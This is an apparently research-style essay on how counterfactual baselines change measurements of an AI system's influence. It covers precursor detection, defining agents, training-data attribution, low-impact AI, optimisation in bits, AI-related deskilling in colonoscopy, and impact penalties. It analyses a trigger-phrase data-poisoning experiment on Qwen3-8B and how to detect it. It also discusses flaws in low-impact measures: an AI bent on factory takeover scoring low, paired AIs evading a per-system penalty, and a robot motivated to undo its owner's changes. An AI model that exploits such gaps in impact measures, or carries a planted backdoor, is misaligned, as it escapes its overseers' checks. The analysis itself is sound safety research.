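She considered how serious this is. Hypotheses that settle H's behaviour may be so complicated to describe that they get very little weight. Or H may create G only because H predicts how G will behave, in which case the framework can handle the dependence and detection works. Leaving it open whether H creates G raises a different problem. These agents plan for the worst case that a hypothesis allows, which here may be a world where G never exists. Nothing G does could improve on that case, so the hypothesis is liable to be effectively falsified.

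To fix this, she proposes what she calls soft counterfactuals, which also consider coarser versions of Θ. These leave out some detail and aren't much more complex to describe, and she hopes that at least one of them leaves the creation of G uncertain.

Kosoy allows for a different choice by dropping information, rather than by positing a small miracle as Lewis does. This still requires choosing among the four events, because someone has to decide how much information to drop. A coarser hypothesis that leaves open only the manager's decision in month 12 retains the year of hiring, while one that leaves open the founder's idea does not.

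### The definition and replacement

Now suppose the original rival is absent, but another team would have run exactly the same code if S's developers had not, releasing its copy in month 18. The universe would have run that code whatever S's developers had done, so none of them is a precursor. In the framework, it doesn't matter who runs a program or how many copies there are. As Kosoy put it to Filan, "Either I exist or I don't exist." The one exception is a developer who could also have stopped the second team. She is still a precursor, because some policy of hers would have prevented the code from running at all.

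If the second team's code would have differed by one line that affects nothing users see, S's developers are precursors again, but the baseline total is still 1,150 and the influence of S is still zero.

The definition can also miss a large difference. If the second team runs the identical code, but only from month 24, and the code makes the same error, the baseline is 6 × 100 − 50 = 550 and the influence of S is +600. S's developers still aren't precursors under the definition, because the code would have run eventually.

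Two teams rarely produce identical code unless one copies from the other. Training usually starts from random numbers, and different numbers produce a different program, even if the two programs behave almost alike. An engineer who could have chosen other starting numbers is therefore a precursor of S, although her choice may have made no noticeable difference.

This makes being a precursor a poor indicator of influence, but it doesn't count heavily against PreDCA, which needs to find an AI's makers and can discard irrelevant candidates later. Missing a maker would be worse, and that could happen with exact replacement.

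### When is a similar system the same system?

The trouble comes from treating any change to the code as producing a different system. In their analysis of the logic of computational artefacts, Angius and Primiero use "identity" only for the relation that an instance of an artefact has to itself. Two distinct artefacts can only be related as copies, which may be exact, inexact or approximate. On their usage, the second team's program is not S, even with identical code.

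For measuring influence, similarity of behaviour seems more useful than similarity of code. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a suggestion for comparing policies, though for another purpose, which is to get near-copies to cooperate in games. Kosoy imagines agents that learn their goals when they start up, so that a policy pairs each possible goal with a way of behaving. The set of all these pairs is the policy's graph. The distance between two graphs A and B is then

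D(A, B) = max( sup over a in A of d(a, B), sup over b in B of d(b, A) ),

where d(a, B) is the distance from the point a to the nearest point of B. This is called the Hausdorff distance. It is small only if every point on each graph has a close counterpart on the other.

For a product like S, one could use pairs of requests and responses instead. Since the measure depends on the largest gap, a version of S without the error in month 25 might be far from the actual S, even if the two agreed on every other request. Averaging over requests would make the distance small. The largest gap seems better for assessing the risk of a rare disaster, and the average for assessing everyday usefulness. With either measure, someone still has to decide what distance counts as small enough.

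The result can depend on what counts as S. If only the exact program counts, a history with different starting numbers already lacks S, and the influence of S is about zero. If anything this team would have built counts, the history must also lack the team, and the influence is +250. If any system that does the same job for the same customers counts, the history must also lack the rival, so the baseline is zero and the influence is the full 1,150.

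An analyst can avoid most of this by describing the baseline directly. If the baseline is "no project by this team, and a rival yielding 90 units a month from month 20", the influence is +250 whether or not anyone calls the rival "the same system".

### The cost of going back to the beginning

If history diverges in month 0, the analyst must guess what would have happened over thirty months, including where the engineers would have gone, what the investors would have funded and when somebody else would have found the published method. If it diverges in month 18, the rival already has a team, some working code and a release schedule, which all carry over from the actual record.

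The record after month 0 is also of limited help, because it describes a rival that lost staff to S's developers and read their work. To estimate from it how the rival would have done without the project, the analyst first has to remove the project's effects, which are part of what the comparison is meant to measure.

Each month of error about the rival's arrival changes the baseline by 90 units. Suppose the evidence in month 18 places the arrival between months 23 and 26 if the developers withhold S. The influence of releasing S is then between +520 and +790. In a history without the project, the rival might arrive anywhere between months 17 and 26, which puts the project's influence between −20 and +790. Evidence about how soon rivals have followed earlier systems could narrow the range of arrival dates, but until it does, nobody can be sure that the project did any good.

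## What is measured if the training run is changed?

If history diverges during training, the developers of system S are still working and still have their money and design, so they will usually end up with some system. The baseline therefore tends to contain a different system rather than none, and the influence figure compares S with its replacement. The +150 for a failed run that the developers repeated was one such comparison.

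### No run, another seed or other data

Suppose the manager refuses to approve the run in month 12. If the project ends there, the influence of S is +340, as before. If she changes her mind two months later and the delayed run produces the same S, with the same error, the baseline is 10 × 100 − 50 = 950 and the influence is +200. As with the blocked start signal, the figure depends on whether anybody tries again.

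A smaller change is to use a different random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting parameter values and the order of the training examples. With another seed, the developers release a system closely related to S on the same day. Suppose one seed in five leads to the error in month 25. The expected baseline is then 1,200 − 10 = 1,190 and the influence is −40, which measures the bad luck of this run. If every seed leads to the error, the influence is zero, and an investigator should look for the cause in something all the runs share.

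The developers might have changed the training data. Suppose S made the error because its data included some outdated manuals. Without them, it would have avoided the error but been slightly less useful, at 98 units a month. The baseline is then 12 × 98 = 1,176, so including the manuals lowered the total by 26 units. The developers could also have changed the objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve. This may alter almost every response, which makes the record of S's actual behavior a poorer guide to the baseline.

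Engineers can test these suppositions by training again, though for a large system each test may cost about as much as the original run.

### Would the system have adapted?

The training data might also have been different because the world was different. Suppose S gives tax advice. If the tax rules had changed before training, S would have learned the new rules, but if they had changed just after training, S would have kept applying the old ones. The date of the change affects how S would have behaved and, on one definition, whether S counts as an agent.

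*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system whose policy would adapt if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

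pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it goes left, the chance is 0.30, so it learns to go right.

An ordinary causal model of this example has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual location of the cheese. Mechanisms can influence one another, so the model can include an arrow from the usual location of the cheese to the mouse's policy.

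If q changes from 0.9 to 0.1 in every round while the mouse is still learning, the mouse learns to go left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time. If q changes in only a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse goes right as usual and its chance of getting the cheese is 30%. Kenton and colleagues call the early change a pre-policy intervention and the late one a post-policy intervention. A question about what would have happened "if the cheese had usually been on the left" therefore has two answers, depending on which intervention the asker means.

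The experimental method for finding agents is to hold all variables fixed except two, vary one of them and check whether the other responds. This shows that the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese. A further test shows which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the cheese is made independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The method provably identifies decisions and goals correctly under several assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which real animals and trained models rarely do.

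### Whether training is part of the system

Whether a simpler device, such as a thermostat, is an agent under the definition depends on how much of its history one includes. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall behaves as before, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The larger system, made up of the thermostat and the process that created it, is therefore an agent because it adapts to the change.

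Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Most systems trained this way would follow a different policy only if somebody retrained them in a different environment. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally does not.

They accept that having to consider a system's creation may seem inconvenient. They reply that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that anyone trying to detect goal-directed behaviour will often want to include that process. This seems right for many safety questions, because a frozen policy can still carry out the strategy that training selected, whether or not it counts as an agent.

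One of their examples concerns systems that recommend content, which some researchers worry push users towards extreme views because extreme users click more predictably. An earlier paper proposed having the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and concluded that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of past users. If people had reacted differently to recommendations, the records would have been different, and so would the predictions and the policy trained on them. The system is therefore adapting to how its recommendations change people. An analyst who altered people's reactions only after training would see no adaptation and might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

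The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model includes a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct, the method identifies the blueprint as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the method identifies the thermometer itself as the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Similarly, if a model of S leaves out the training run, the method could attribute to S an adaptation that its developers and their training process produced.

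### Objections to including the creation process

In the comments on the authors' forum post, also called *Discovering Agents*, one reader objected that most people think of agents as physical systems. A thermostat plus the history of its design is a strange object to call an agent. The objection is partly to the word "agent", and the reader suggested "consequentialist" instead.

Another reader objected that the definition works only after somebody has separated policies from ordinary events, a separation that doesn't exist in nature. The reader asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant goes into battle because it somehow represents a wish to save its queen. The reader doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

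One author agreed that the method relies on this separation, but said that repeated situations provide a natural one. Whatever stays the same within a round and can change between rounds belongs with the mechanisms. The author said the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The author also hoped to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. A human would qualify, since people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

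A drawback of the reply about evolution is that the definition then applies to a great deal, if one goes back far enough. Nearly any useful part of a living thing would have been different if its ancestors had lived elsewhere.

The separation into rounds also fits some systems badly. The first reader pointed out that an agent capable of reflection can change its policy in response to a single event. Language models raise a similar difficulty, because a model whose parameters never change can still read about new tax rules in its instructions and apply them. One can describe this as a fixed policy with a new input, in which case the model has not adapted, or as a new policy that the model forms while reading, in which case it has.

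A later post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by intervening on mechanisms at different timescales. For S, this would mean stating how long before the moment of interest the world changed. If the developers retrain S every three months, S might fail to adapt to new tax rules within a week but succeed within half a year.

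This seems better than asking for a single yes or no, at least for measuring influence. An early change tests the developers, the training process and S together, while a late one tests S alone, so the two results don't conflict.

### The influence of a single training example

Researchers who study training data consider much smaller changes to a run. They want to know which of the thousands of examples made a model behave as it does, so that they can find mislabelled or malicious ones. Their methods often rank the same examples differently. The researchers usually attribute this to approximation error, because few have the compute to retrain a model once for each example and the rest have to estimate the results.

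Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many of these methods are answering different questions. On their account, a claim about influence needs a specification with three parts:

- the behaviour to explain, such as the score the model gives to an answer
- the intervention on the example, such as removing it or giving it more weight
- the training process that turns this intervention into a new model, such as retraining from the start or adjusting the finished model by one step

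Write θ for the actual model, θₖ for the model that results from the intervention on example k, and B(q; θ) for the behaviour of a model on a query q. The influence of example k is

I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)],

where E is the average over any randomness in training. The subtraction runs the opposite way from the one used for S, so a negative result from removing an example means that the example supported the behaviour.

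The third part of the specification largely determines the divergence point. History diverges before the run begins if the counterfactual involves retraining, but only at the end if it involves a one-step adjustment, which leaves the whole run unchanged.

Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing images to separate the effect of the choice of question from approximation error. The classifier has a single best solution for any set of training data, so they could compute the effects of each change accurately. They trained it on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them by influence, using three random seeds. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

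| Two ways of asking the question | Kendall's τ | Overlap among the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the loss, or on the margin over the strongest wrong answer | 0.747 | 93% |
| Effect on the loss, or on the raw score of the right answer | 0.408 | 79% |
| Remove the example, or add extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% |
| Adjust the model by one step, or by five | 0.957 | 91% |
| Adjust the model by one step, or re-optimise it fully | 0.043 | 38% |

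The loss measures error and falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. It can disagree with the raw score because an example may raise the right answer's score but raise a wrong answer's score even more, so that the right answer's probability falls. Better computation would not remove this disagreement.

The 0.043 is the most striking figure but somewhat less clean than the others, because it compares an exact one-step change with a linear calculation of how the best solution would respond to a tiny extra weight, with a small correction added for stability. The 0.408 doesn't have this complication and is enough to establish the main claim. But for anyone who only wants the most influential examples, 0.408 overstates the difference, since the two lists of the top 5% overlapped by 79%.

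In a small neural network trained on photographs, the rankings by loss and by raw score had a τ of 0.501. Removing examples and adding weight to them gave rankings that were almost unrelated, with τ between −0.052 and 0.060. Such a network has no single best solution, so this result is harder to interpret.

Li and colleagues then mislabelled a fifth of the training photographs and tried to find them. One method, TracIn, compares how training on an example would change the model with how improving the chosen behaviour would change it, and adds up the results over versions saved during the run. Of the tenth of photographs that TracIn ranked as most harmful, 53.7% were mislabelled when the researchers measured behaviour by the loss, and 83.1% when they used the raw score. The same switch lowered another method's figure from 65.1% to 49.2%. So anyone using these methods has to choose the method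 and the measure of behaviour together.

### Why redundant examples score low

Suppose ten training documents contain the same false claim, and a model that has read k of them repeats the claim with probability 1 − (½)ᵏ. With all ten, the probability is about 99.9%. Removing one document lowers it by only about 0.1 percentage points, because the model still learns the claim from the other nine. If each document is scored by the effect of removing it alone, the ten scores add up to about one percentage point, but removing all ten together lowers the probability by 99.9 points.

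This is close to overdetermination, in which each of several causes was enough to produce the outcome. Removing documents one at a time can therefore make a body of data look harmless when it produced nearly the whole effect. Conversely, if a model needs both of two documents to learn something, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so adding the two scores counts it twice.

Li and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The trained model gave the wrong answer in 80.9% of such cases. They then removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked as most influential on the answer's raw score, and trained again. The rate fell to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% they got by removing exactly the 500 harmful examples.

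On average, about 84% of the examples TracIn selected were harmful, so roughly 80 harmful examples must have stayed in the data, too few to teach the behaviour. If the effect were shared equally among the removed examples, each would account for only about 0.15 percentage points. If the model learned the behaviour well before it had seen all 500, removing one would probably have had even less effect.

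Scores that use only the finished model have a related weakness. For a model with a single output, the one-step score that Li and colleagues derive is approximately

−η × b × K × t.

Here η is the size of the step, b is how strongly the behaviour responds to the model's output on the query, K is how much a change in the output on the training example changes the output on the query, and t is how strongly the training loss still pushes the output on that example. Once a model predicts an example well, t is close to zero. Ten copies of a document help the model learn its contents, so by the end of training each copy may score low even though the ten together had a large effect.

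TracIn also uses versions of the model from earlier in the run, when t may still be large. In the test with Qwen3-8B, about 84% of the examples it ranked in the top tenth were harmful, against 22% for a similar method that uses only the finished model. Redundancy may explain part of that gap, since the 500 harmful examples all taught much the same thing, but the test didn't separate its effect from that of other differences between early and late versions of the model.

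## What is measured if the system is never deployed?

By the day of its release, system S exists and people have made plans around it. Customers have cancelled contracts for older products, and the rival has set its schedule expecting S to be on sale. If history diverges at this point, the baseline includes those preparations and whatever people do when S is not released. The influence figure then measures the effect of running S in a world that has already prepared for it.

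People's reactions can raise or lower the figure. The +610 for withholding S is correct only if the rival still finishes in month 24. But if the developers cancel the release, some of their engineers may leave. If the rival hires them and finishes in month 22, it produces 8 × 90 = 720 units, and the influence of S falls to +430.

Or suppose the rival stays on schedule, but customers scrapped their old tools just before the release. If S is released they lose nothing, because it does the same work. If it isn't, they lose 20 units a month until the rival arrives, so the baseline is 540 − 120 = 420 and the influence is +730. The extra 120 units are a real loss that S prevents, but customers faced it only because they expected S. If nobody had conceived S, they would have kept their tools.

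### A start signal that almost always gets through

Armstrong and Levinstein put the divergence at this point by having the AI's start signal pass through an unstable gas. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it. They define an AI as having a low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

One of their proposals for measuring the difference is to describe the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for one possible combination of values. The AI then pays a penalty of

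R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |,

which is the largest gap between the probability of any combination with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The AI maximises u − μR, where u is its score for the task and μ sets how much low impact matters.

The designers built the AI to use it, so they want X to be almost certain. The definition still works, because the probabilities given ¬X don't depend on how likely ¬X was, as long as ¬X had some chance of happening.

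The gas matters because an AI being off is normally informative. If a company holds back systems mainly after bad test results, learning that one is off suggests that it was a worse system, which brings in the back-tracking that Lewis wanted to exclude. A random blockage in a gas is unrelated to the test results, so learning about it doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the past. In this counterfactual, the system still passed its tests and the staff are still waiting for it to start.

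The blockage therefore does the job of Lewis's small miracle: it makes history diverge at the last moment, for a trivial and local reason.

Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. They note that someone who cares about what X causes, rather than what X is evidence for, may prefer a counterfactual. If whatever blocks deployment is independent of everything before it, the two methods should give nearly the same answer. They can differ when a manager decides whether to deploy the system, because the manager's reasons may depend on earlier events.

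Few companies will send a launch command through a gas, but they can randomise a release. If a lottery decides which customers get S first, each customer's draw works as an off-signal. This compares having S with not having it while other customers do, which is narrower than a comparison with a world where nobody has it.

### Trying again

If the signal were blocked, the designers would probably try again. Suppose S's launch fails in month 18 and succeeds a month later, and the same error still occurs in month 25. The baseline is then 11 × 100 − 50 = 1,050, and the influence is +100. If the repair takes a day instead of a month, the influence is about 3 units. This figure mostly measures how quickly people can repeat a launch.

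Retries are a more serious problem for a low-impact AI. If the designers restart it the next day, the world given ¬X also contains the AI and everything it does. An AI that intended to take over every factory on Earth would also take them over in the baseline, a day late. Many of the facts in V would soon be similar in both worlds, so R could be small. The definition works only if nobody ever starts the AI in the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting another proposal to make the AI disregard later attempts, but they leave out the details.

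They also point out that people who saw the signal fail would question their probability estimates. If engineers had put the chance of a blockage at one in a billion, they might well suspect sabotage and start an investigation. The investigation's effects would come from the way the AI failed to start, rather than from the AI's absence. A more common blockage would cause less alarm but would also leave the AI off more often.

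The baseline also has to specify which other systems are running. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine deflecting an asteroid with a laser that needs two coordinates to aim. An AI called Alice works out one, and an AI called Bob works out the other. The designers give each AI a goal that counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses the asteroid no matter what Alice does, so giving the right coordinate counts as low impact for her, and the same holds for Bob. Both are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it away from the Earth.

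The proposal is meant to get useful work out of low-impact systems. It also shows how badly a mistaken assumption about other systems can distort a measurement of influence. Withholding Alice means that the asteroid hits if Bob is running, but changes nothing if Bob is off.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

Researchers who want to know how strongly a system steers the world also compare it with a world that lacks the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a measure in bits. Rank the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and find the share that are at least as good as the outcome that occurred. The score is

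−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

If there are eight equally likely outcomes and the best one occurs, the share is 1/8 and the score is 3 bits. Halving the share adds one bit. The score depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another.

The result depends heavily on how likely each outcome would have been without the system. Getting a glass of water is easy beside a tap and very hard in a desert, but a count that treats every conceivable outcome as equally likely gives both the same score. Matt MacDermott, who helped propose measuring how fast agents adapt, instead uses the probabilities one would assign to each outcome if the system were absent.

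In his example, somebody builds a robot to tidy a room. She thinks the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot. She puts the robot in, and the room ends up tidy. The robot scores 11 bits, because 2048 is 2^11.

The same measure applies to one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, in which an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. The random choice has a 1/1000 chance of being the best-performing stock, so an AI that picks it scores about 10 bits.

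Now take a variant of the robot example in which the owner buys the robot. If she had never bought it, she would have arranged for another one with probability 1/2, and that one would certainly have tidied the room. The probability of a tidy room in the baseline is then

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2048 ≈ 0.5002,

and the score is about 1 bit. If she had bought the robot but left it in its box, and made no other arrangement, the score would still be 11 bits. The robot and the tidy room are the same in both cases, and only the divergence point has moved.

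The fall from 11 bits to 1 exaggerates the effect of replacement here. Measured as a difference in probability, the robot's influence only halves, from almost 100 percentage points to about 50. Bits are very sensitive to small chances of success in the baseline. If the chance of another robot were just 1%, the score would drop to 6.6 bits, although this robot would still have raised the chance of a tidy room by 99 points. Bits are useful for measuring how surprising a result would be without the system, but they can mislead if read as a measure of benefit.

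Another worry is that a measure based on probabilities might vanish as the observer learns more, since somebody who knows exactly how the robot works isn't surprised when it tidies the room. MacDermott answers that the relevant uncertainty is about the room without the robot. If the observer becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy, the score goes up. One could also avoid talk of belief by making the same mess twice and recording what happens, once with the robot and once without it.

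This answer seems right, though the measure still behaves oddly at the extremes. An observer who knew for certain that the room would have stayed untidy would put the probability at zero, which makes the score infinite. If she knew for certain that somebody else would have tidied it, the score would be zero.

### Forgetting the agent

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, objects that a baseline like MacDermott's requires an observer to forget the agent while keeping the rest of her model of the world. It isn't clear how she could do this, because her other beliefs are connected with the agent.

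Suppose an observer knows that the room contains a robot, a charging station and a receipt. If she forgets only the robot, the other two still suggest that there is one. If she forgets those as well, she has to decide where to stop. Perhaps the owner gave away her broom when the robot arrived. If the observer forgets that too, she will assume that the owner still has the broom and may sweep the floor herself.

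Deciding how much to forget is therefore much like deciding when history diverges. An observer who remembers the charging station, the receipt and the missing broom imagines that the owner bought the robot but never switched it on, while one who forgets all three imagines that the owner never bought it.

A random off-signal largely removes the difficulty for the first of these histories. The observer can take her beliefs from just before the robot was due to start and add that the signal failed. She has nothing to forget, because those beliefs did not yet include a working robot. Demski's objection still applies to a history in which the owner never bought the robot, since nobody took a suitable record of the world just before the purchase.

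### Colonoscopy with the AI on and off

Doctors who work with an AI may start to work differently when they don't have it. If they do, switching the AI off does not restore the situation before it arrived. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found signs of such a change at four Polish clinics (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths that could become cancerous, the most important of which are adenomas. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Because they were taking part in a randomised trial, the date of each examination then determined whether the AI came on automatically or stayed off. This closely resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's start signal, except that the AI stayed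 off for nearly half of the examinations.

Budzyń and colleagues looked at about three months on either side of the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
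| After the introduction | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Comparing examinations with and without the AI after its introduction gives an estimate of the effect of switching it off for the day. In that comparison, the AI raised the detection rate by about 3.0 percentage points. The baseline for estimating the effect of never introducing the AI is the earlier period, when the detection rate was about 3.1 points higher than it later was with the AI.

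For every 1,000 patients, doctors using the AI found adenomas in about 30 more patients than they did on days without it, but in about 31 fewer than they did before they had it. The two results differ by six percentage points, which is how far the doctors' unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused that fall, the gain measured within the later period is a recovery of about half the loss it caused.

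A system's influence therefore grows as its users come to depend on it, when influence is measured against switching the system off. If the doctors' unaided rate had dropped to 10%, the AI's influence on this measure would have been about +15 points, but patients would have been no better off than they actually were.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could also affect the randomised trials that made such systems look useful. Zhou's assessment of their study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), cites an analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. If the doctors in the unaided groups had already grown used to AI, part of that eight-point benefit might come from a decline in their own performance. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

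### How certain are the figures?

The fall in unaided detection is the best-supported result, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The two influence figures are much less certain. A simple calculation from the counts gives an interval from −1.5 to +7.5 points when using the AI is compared with switching it off, and from −7.5 to +1.4 points when it is compared with the period before the AI. Budzyń and colleagues' adjusted analysis also found no significant difference between examinations with the AI and those before it. The data are good evidence that the two baselines differ, but they don't show whether the AI helped or harmed by either measure.

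It is uncertain whether the AI caused the fall, because the clinics were not randomly assigned to introduce it. After the introduction, the patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. The fall remained after adjustment for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but the groups may have differed in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

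The clinics also saw more of these patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani notes that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. That is possible, but the numbers probably overstate the change in workload. They cover only diagnostic examinations, which the clinics had more room for because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The suspension could also matter because it brought in patients from the waiting list, who may have differed from earlier patients.

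Zhou's main concerns are unmeasured differences between the patients and the lack of data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The fall was also largest at the two clinics with the highest rates beforehand. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a clinic that does unusually well for three months will probably do worse in the next three, regardless of its equipment.

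Osmani also doubts that doctors who averaged over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Either a lost skill or a changed habit would lower the baseline measured with the system switched off, but a habit may be easier to reverse.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the result but dispute that it is necessarily bad. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to other parts, such as exposing all of the bowel wall. They recommend regular practice with the AI off. If such practice works, the AI's influence would be smaller when measured against switching it off, because the doctors would cope better without it.

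In a reply in the same journal, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as designed to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions, which seems fair. The drop in detected adenomas would also matter less if the missed ones were mostly harmless, and the average number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same before and after. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, a review of detection methods, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that the AI systems reduce cancer or deaths from it.

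### What happens when the AI is removed

The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days but still used it on others. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of removing it completely in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

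| Endoscopists | Before | With the AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. The apparent lasting gain among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

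They suggest that the decline in Poland may fade after the AI is gone. If so, switching the AI off for a day and removing it permanently are different baselines, and permanent removal may end up close to a history in which nobody introduced the AI. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting decline. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval allows a fall of about five points, not much less than the six in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

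Okumura and colleagues ran a longer study, which covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls this result reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

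Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway. If the same doctors would have got better without the AI, a steady unaided rate could conceal a loss. The period before the AI's introduction therefore becomes a poorer stand-in for "never introduced" as time passes.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with the AI and for a time without it. These would help, but a doctor who starts with the AI may carry its effects into the unaided period. To measure both baselines at once, researchers could randomly assign some clinics to go without the AI for the whole trial and others to use it except on randomly chosen days. The first group would show what happens if nobody introduces the AI, and the second group's days without it would show what happens when an AI already in use is switched off for the day.

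## What is measured if a single decision is changed?

History can also diverge after release, at a single decision by system S. The influence figure then measures that decision against whichever one replaces it.

### What replaces the decision

S's error in month 25 cost 50 units. Suppose S made it by choosing the wrong one of four settings for a customer's factory. Of the other three, the best setting would have cost nothing, the factory's usual setting would have cost 20 units, and the last would have cost 70. If S had chosen no setting, the factory would have stopped, which would have cost 80. If S had faced the same choice again, it would have picked the best setting nine times in ten and otherwise repeated the error.

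| What replaces the error | Expected cost | Baseline total | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best setting | 0 | 1,200 | −50 |
| S choosing again | 5 | 1,195 | −45 |
| The factory's normal setting | 20 | 1,180 | −30 |
| One of the four settings at random | 35 | 1,165 | −15 |
| No setting | 80 | 1,120 | +30 |

The earlier figure of −50 compares S's choice with the best alternative, so it measures the avoidable loss. The −30 is what the customer lost by letting S decide instead of leaving the factory alone. The −45 mostly measures bad luck, because S usually gets this choice right. If S made the same error every time, this last figure would be zero, and the fault would lie in how S generally chooses.

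The +30 is correct too, but it compares S's choice with a shutdown that nobody would have wanted. A company could use it to describe a costly error as a saving.

### Doing nothing, and since when

"Doing nothing" can mean never having acted or stopping now. Naiff and Goel compare these two baselines with a third, the world as it was when the agent started, following earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. The aim is to penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires.

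Suppose a gardening robot starts work at 8:00 in a greenhouse with a white door and a wilting seedling. At 9:00 it waters the seedling, which would otherwise have died by noon. At 10:00 it opens a valve that will flood the floor overnight. At 11:00 the owner paints the door green. At noon the robot decides what to do next, and it will lose points for any difference between the world and the baseline.

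| Baseline | Door | Seedling | Floor next morning | What the robot can gain by doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at 8:00 | White | Wilting | Dry | Painting the door white again |
| The robot never acts | Green | Dead | Dry | Killing the seedling |
| The robot does nothing from noon on | Green | Alive | Flooded | Nothing, even by closing the valve |

Comparing the world with its initial state attributes every change to the robot, including changes its owner makes. This gives the robot a reason to undo or prevent what other people do, which Naiff and Goel call the interference problem.

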